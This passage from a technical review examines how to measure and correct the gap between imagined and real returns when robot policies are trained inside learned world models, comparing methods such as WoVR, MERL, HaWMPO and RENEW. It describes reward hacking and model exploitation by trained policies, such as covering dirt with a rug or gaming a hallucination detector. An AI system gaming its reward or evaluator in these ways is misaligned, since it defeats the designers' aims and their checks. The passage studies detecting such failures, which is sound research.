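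Comparing imagined and realized returns over H steps misses a false reward that arrives after step H. Suppose a robot stacks a block badly at step 10, and the tower falls at step 60. A world model that wrongly predicts the tower will stay standing may still predict the first 50 rewards perfectly, so comparing only those 50 steps would show no gap.

Adding the critic's value to the end of the real run would bring the critic's own errors into the realized return, as explained earlier. It is safer to extend the real run until later rewards hardly matter. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rewards after step H can add at most

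$$\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

to the return. Reducing this to 1% of the largest possible return takes 44 steps with γ = 0.9, but 1,533 with DreamerV3's 0.997. That many steps may be too expensive on a robot. The evaluator should then report the largest amount that the missing rewards could add.

#### A reward that misses the designers' aim

Imagined and realized returns can both be correct and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward whenever its camera detects no dirt, and it learns to cover the dirt with a rug. If the world model predicts this accurately, the return gap is zero, even though the robot is reward hacking, which is a different problem from model exploitation.

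The scoring formula of Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, shows how much depends on the definition of success. It rates a robot's actions from 0 to 1 for progress (P), choice of the right goal (G), handling of objects (M), stability (E) and safety (S):

$$(0.35P+0.30G+0.20M+0.15E)\,(0.35+0.65S)$$

An attempt rated zero for safety and perfect for everything else would score 0.35, but a further rule caps scores at 0.339 when safety is low. A reward based only on whether the robot finished the task would give the same attempt the maximum score.

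The designers may also have chosen the wrong weights for this formula. Comparing imagined and realized returns cannot test the weights, because both returns use the same formula. The designers have to check the outcome separately, for example by watching real episodes or counting collisions.

### Testing the scorer on known outcomes

Kong and colleagues train a separate network, called an auditor, to recognize when imagined scores are too high. Their reward model scores imagined videos of short robot actions, and a simulator executes the same actions to provide a real score. The auditor learns to flag cases with an imagined score of at least 0.58, a real score of at most 0.42 and a difference of at least 0.20. The full dataset contains 32,000 pairs of imagined and real runs, and the auditor trains on pairs that were not used to train the reward model.

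The researchers used the auditor to choose training examples for a robot policy. An alternative replaced an existing example only if its imagined score was more than 0.15 higher and the auditor's risk estimate was at most 0.5. The resulting policies succeeded in 76.25% of trials, 3 percentage points more than policies trained on the existing examples. The auditor accounted for 1.47 points of this gain. In a test on recorded videos of real robots, clean completions among 60 selected examples rose from 35 to 42.

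The auditor learns from real outcomes, but its inputs are the reward model's predictions and simple measures of the imagined video, such as image quality. If a false success produces the same inputs as a true one, the auditor cannot tell them apart. Each action sequence also lasts at most eight commands, or 0.4 seconds, so the auditor can miss mistakes whose consequences appear later.

The reward model was a large source of error even without imagined videos. When Kong and colleagues trained it on recordings of the real actions instead, it picked the best of five candidates 51% of the time. The rate was 33% with imagined videos, and 30% with only the first image, the instruction and the actions.

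A simpler check is to run a scorer on attempts known to have failed. *Rollback* ran its reward model on its 40 imagined replays of failed attempts to extract a block, and the model classified none of them as successes. The reward model evaluates videos and was trained on recordings with success labels, so it does not depend on a critic's estimates. The check matters because a false success would teach the robot to repeat a failed action.

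The replays contain only failures, however, so a scorer that labeled every attempt a failure would also pass. Adding known successes would show whether the scorer can recognize them. The test also covers only one of the paper's three tasks. Its actions come from real attempts, but a policy that trains against the reward model may find new kinds of failure that the model scores as successes. The test set should therefore include attempts that scored highly in imagination but failed in reality, and the evaluator should add new ones as the policy changes.

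The number of independent failures determines how much a perfect result proves. If a scorer accepts none of n independent failures, the 95% upper limit on its false-success rate is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This formula gives the 31% limit mentioned earlier for the eight original episodes in *Rollback*. Even if all 40 replays were independent, the limit would still be 7%. Showing that the rate is below 5% requires 59 independent failures with no false successes.

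## Can measured gaps be used to correct training?

Researchers can use a measured gap during training to decide when to stop optimizing, how long to make the imagined rollouts, and when to collect real data. Most published methods use easier-to-obtain substitutes, such as disagreement between models or prediction errors on stored recordings. Measuring the return gap itself requires real rollouts of the current policy, which training in a world model is meant to reduce.

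### Ensemble validation and short rollouts

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), Kurutach and co-workers try to limit exploitation without measuring the gap. They train a policy on several learned models and validate it across all of them. A policy that benefits from one model's mistake is unlikely to improve in models without that mistake. Suppose one of five models wrongly predicts that an agent can pass through a maze wall. A route through the wall raises the imagined return in that model but not in the other four, which is a sign to stop optimizing and collect more data. They report that training with a single model tended to suffer from model bias and failed to produce a good policy.

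This check compares imagined returns only with each other. If all five models treat the wall as open, the policy's imagined return improves in all five. Models trained on the same recordings are likely to share some mistakes. Berger and colleagues found that in Dreamer-style latent models, disagreement can stay low while the physical error grows.

In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner and co-workers combine an ensemble with short imagined rollouts that branch off from recorded states. They choose the rollout length by estimating how well the model generalizes beyond its training data. They call this combination "sufficient to prevent model exploitation", but that is an experimental result and may not hold for other tasks. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends the method by adapting the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable. It also explains that very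 short rollouts stay closer to the old recordings, so they show less of the current policy's effects, which are part of what makes imagined data useful.

Shortening rollouts also has little effect on a gap caused by the critic, because shorter rollouts rely more on the critic's estimate. Shortening them poses a different difficulty when the only reward comes at the end of a long task, as in many robot experiments.

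### Robot policies trained in video world models

Several studies from 2026 train vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policy first imitates demonstrations, then practises in a world model that generates video of its actions' results. A learned scorer judges whether each generated attempt succeeded, so the return gap is the imagined success rate minus the real one. The training algorithm compares each attempt with others in the same group, so it needs no critic.

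*WoVR* illustrates the problem with a grasp that succeeds in the generated video but fails when the robot executes it. Its first remedy shortens the prediction, but not the task, by starting some imagined rollouts near the point where the original policy typically fails. The researchers choose one such point per task. The world model receives the first frame of a recorded episode and the four frames just before that point, so it does not have to generate the earlier part of the task.

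The second remedy refits the world model to the changed policy. The researchers train the first world model on 1,500 episodes from the original policy and improve the policy inside it. They then collect 1,000 episodes with the improved policy and use them to refine the model.

They tested this on LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks in a conventional simulator, which stands in for the real environment. Starting from a policy with minimal demonstrations, average success rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. Training directly in the simulator with the same budget of 2,500 episodes reached only 44.6%. With a stronger initial policy, *WoVR* raised success from 88.1% to 96.0%. The researchers tested the remedies separately on two of the four task groups:

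| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 50.0% |
| World model trained on 1,500 episodes from the original policy | 75.8% |
| World model trained on 2,500 episodes from the original policy | 77.5% |
| Refitted world model, all rollouts from the start of the task | 79.7% |
| Refitted world model, some rollouts from critical points | 82.5% |

With the total held at 2,500 episodes, collecting 1,000 of them with the improved policy added 5.0 percentage points, and starting near critical points added 2.8. Most of the improvement over the original policy came before any refitting. The paper gives no error bars for these comparisons.

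*WoVR* also measures the gap directly by plotting success in the world model and in LIBERO during training. Imagined success could keep rising while real success lagged behind before the refit, but the two curves were more consistent afterward. We would expect this if the policy had begun to exploit the first model, but the paper gives no figures for the gap. The two curves may also cover different start states, because some training rollouts begin partway through the task. The refit followed a two-stage schedule, so the experiment does not test using the gap to decide when to refit.

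For physical robots, the paper reports only final success rates. In 90 trials on each of two arms, the rate rose from 51.1% to 80.0% on one and from 15.5% to 28.9% on the other. The policies transferred to real hardware, but these results do not measure how much the world model overestimated their performance.

#### Two rounds on a physical robot

*World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai et al., 2026) uses a similar cycle of policy training and model refitting. It focuses on near-successes, in which a small error makes the robot miss its goal. Video models often show such attempts succeeding, so the training data includes them. Leaving them out reduced the share of generated videos with the correct outcome from 90% to 54% in a test on real robot recordings.

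They ran two rounds on two physical tasks:

| Task | Original policy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

In the second round, policy training restarted from the original policy in a world model refitted with data from the first round, so the additional gain did not come from training the same policy for longer. That gain is uncertain because, if each figure comes from 30 attempts, as in the first round, the second round added eight successes in 60 attempts, which is only about 1.5 standard errors. The total improvement over both rounds is much larger than chance would explain.

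After the first round, the cube-pushing policy had learned to move in front of the cube. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it is also model exploitation because the world model predicted the outcome incorrectly. Even so, the policy's real success rate rose from 26.7% to 40.0%. A policy can therefore exploit the model and still improve in reality, so it may be worth keeping while the model is repaired.

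The training curves for these two tasks show success inside the world model, while the final results come from the physical robot. The paper does not report the gap between them. Anyone who read the curves as real success rates would miss any overestimate.

### Adjusting imagination to prediction error

*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) introduces MERL, which uses the world model's reliability to control training automatically. In each stage, MERL collects six real episodes, updates the world model, and replays the recorded actions in it. It then combines two errors into one number, $\varepsilon_s$: the difference between the predicted and recorded images, and the error in a network's estimates of progress towards success. A running average of this number determines a confidence score:

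$$\tilde\varepsilon_s=\beta\,\tilde\varepsilon_{s-1}+(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_s,\qquad \chi_s=\frac{1}{1+(\tilde\varepsilon_s/\varepsilon_{\text{ref}})^{\kappa}}$$

Here β controls the smoothing, $\varepsilon_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference error, and κ controls how sharply confidence falls as the error grows. The confidence score sets the weight of imagined data in the policy update, ρ, and the rollout length, h:

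$$\rho_s=0.05+0.90\,\chi_s,\qquad h_s=\lfloor 8+24\,\chi_s\rfloor$$

When the smoothed error equals the reference, imagined data have a weight of 50% and rollouts last 20 steps. If the error doubles and κ is 2, the weight falls to 23% and rollouts shorten to 12 steps. MERL also estimates the error of individual rollout segments, uses the more reliable ones more often, and gives them more weight.

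The researchers compared versions of the method on LIBERO-PRO, which changes conditions such as object positions. The last column gives the average number of stages needed to reach 80% success on three task groups and 65% on the hardest one.

| Training method | Final success | Stages to target |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 77.2% | 103.4 |
| Fixed world model | 73.3% | 168.9 |
| Updated world model, fixed use of imagination | 76.2% | 139.6 |
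| Updated world model, adaptive weight and length | 77.9% | 113.2 |
| Full MERL | 79.7% | 92.1 |

Training with imagined data did worse than training on real data alone when the use of the imagined data wasn't controlled. At six episodes per stage, full MERL needed about 553 real episodes to reach the target, while training on real data alone needed 620. MERL also needed extra computation to update the model and generate rollouts.

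MERL's error measure is a proxy for the return gap and can miss exploitation. It has no sign, so a pessimistic model reduces confidence as much as an optimistic one. It replays recorded actions, whereas exploitation may involve actions the policy takes only in imagination. MERL also computes the error on the batch of episodes it has just used to update the model, so the error may be larger on new episodes.

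The estimates for individual segments partly address this, because a separate network predicts the error of segments that have no real counterpart. Its predictions correlated at 0.68 with the actual errors for segments two to four policy calls into a rollout, and at 0.64 for the third and fourth calls alone. Policies trained on the segments that the network rated most reliable averaged a 69.9% success rate during training, compared with 66.7% for those trained on the least reliable segments. The predicted errors are therefore informative, although *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* does not measure whether the return gap shrank.

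On a physical robot, MERL succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, while a version without these controls succeeded in 24. Both trained on a fixed set of demonstrations, so this experiment does not test whether MERL can correct itself using new physical episodes.

### Penalizing or discarding suspicious rollouts

*HaWMPO* trains a detector to score how far a generated clip departs from reality, then uses the score to reduce the reward:

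$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

R is the original reward, H is the hallucination score from 0 to 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. On 50 human-labelled clips, the detector had an AUC of 0.94. With α = 0.3, the penalty raised final success from 69.2% to 77.2% on LIBERO's Spatial tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on its Object tasks, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on its Goal tasks. Raising α to 1 gave 66.2% on the Goal tasks. The best α therefore varies between tasks, and finding it required scores from the true environment. The paper reports final success and the detector's accuracy, but not the return gap.

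A weak penalty can also have no effect on training. With α = 0.3, a false success keeps at least 70% of its reward, while a correctly labeled failure gets none. The training algorithm then normalizes each reward by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If a false success is the only success among eight rollouts, its normalized score is 2.47 whether its reward is 1 or 0.7. The penalty changes this score only when it removes the reward completely or when other rollouts in the group also get a reward.

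Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, instead discard suspicious imagined successes. They replay each successful rollout's actions in the video model with new random noise, and drop the rollout if the second video shows a failure. This raised average success on LIBERO from 49.4% to 52.3% with one world model and from 54.5% to 57.1% with another. The gains were largest on the longest tasks.

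This check needs no real rollouts, but it can catch only errors that don't recur in every replay. It removes a false success 70% of the time if that success appears in 30% of replays, and never if it appears in all of them. Wang and colleagues measure final success rather than the return gap.

### Repairing the model with preferences

*RENEW* corrects the world model without collecting new episodes. A judge compares two predicted transitions and chooses the more physically realistic one. The world model then learns to give the chosen transition a higher probability. If $\ell(A)$ is the log-probability that the model assigns to transition A, the training treats the probability of choosing A over B as

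$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(A)-\ell(B))}}$$

The judge must assess realism, not success. In a maze, a judge asked which route does the task better might choose the one that passes through a wall because it reaches the goal sooner, and that choice would reinforce the model's mistake.

*RENEW* directs most comparisons to states where the members of an ensemble disagree. In 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%. Choosing the states uniformly at random raised it to 93.2%.

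These results do not show that *RENEW* reduces exploitation, because the experiments measured prediction error and uncertainty but did not compare a policy's imagined and realized returns. The judge was also a program that knew the true dynamics, so human judges might do worse. Preferences are an inefficient way to learn a model from scratch. The researchers used a million comparisons to reach errors similar to or lower than those from training on 1,000 real transitions.

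### The cost and delay of real checks

Real episodes can be more valuable for improving the world model than for training the policy directly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their world model on about 500 LIBERO episodes per task group, and the policy trained inside it reached 66.0% average success. A policy trained directly in the simulator with a similar number of episodes reached 47.9%. Episodes collected to measure a gap can later be used as training data, but once the model has trained on them, they no longer provide an independent test of it.

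Small gaps take many real attempts to detect. Suppose the imagined success rate is known to be 70%. If the real rate is 50%, 30 attempts give a standard error of about 9 points, so the 20-point gap is just over two standard errors. If the real rate is 60%, it takes 96 attempts for the 10-point gap to equal two standard errors. Even then, a rule that flags gaps above two standard errors would miss this one about half the time.

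Repeated checks also produce false alarms. If there is no true gap, 20 independent checks under the same rule would produce at least one about 37% of the time. Raising the threshold to 2.8 standard errors reduces this to about 5%, but detecting a gap of the same size then takes nearly twice as many attempts. Frequent checks can use as much data as they are meant to save, as in the adaptive experiment by Chen and colleagues.

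Checking less often lets exploitation continue longer. In *World-VLA-Loop*, one round of policy training takes roughly 25 to 35 hours, so an evaluator who tests the robot only at the end could discover the problem more than a day late. Smoothing adds further delay. Suppose β is 0.9 and MERL's error jumps from half the reference value to twice the reference value. The running average does not exceed the reference until the fourth stage after the jump, and until then imagined data keep a weight of more than 50%. Khassanov's proposed warning signal would not require waiting for real results, but the evidence for it is weak.

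The response to a measured gap should also depend on the realized return. If the gap and the realized return are both rising, the policy is still improving, so refitting the model makes more sense than discarding the policy. If the realized return has clearly fallen, optimization should stop and the policy should be restored from an earlier checkpoint. If that checkpoint is chosen by its realized return, the evaluator should test it again on new episodes.

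### Using the gap as a training target

Training an agent to minimize the gap could reduce the gap without improving its behaviour. The methods described above don't test this, because they train on other signals.

A policy trained only to minimize the gap could learn to do something predictable but useless. In the maze, a dot that never moves has an imagined and a realized return of zero, so its gap is zero. A detour that earns 0.67 in reality and 0.72 in imagination has a gap of 0.05, so training would favour standing still. The closest evidence comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, in which the controller with the smallest gap was not the best in the real game, although they did not train the controllers to reduce the gap.

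The world model could also reduce its average gap without learning that a route is blocked. In the maze where the model treats a wall as open, the route through the wall has a gap of +0.86 and the detour has a gap of 0. Subtracting 0.43 from both imagined returns changes the gaps to +0.43 and −0.43, which average to zero. The model still ranks the impossible route first, so the actor's training still favors it.

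If a learned detector estimates the gap, the policy may find false successes that the detector rates as reliable. The detector in *HaWMPO* performed well on its 50 labelled clips, but that test does not show whether it would stay accurate after a policy had trained against its scores for a long time.

An evaluator can check for all of these problems by holding some real episodes out of training for the policy, the world model and the detector, and by collecting new ones as the policy changes. If the gap shrinks while the realized return stays the same, the predictions may have become more accurate, but the policy has not improved.
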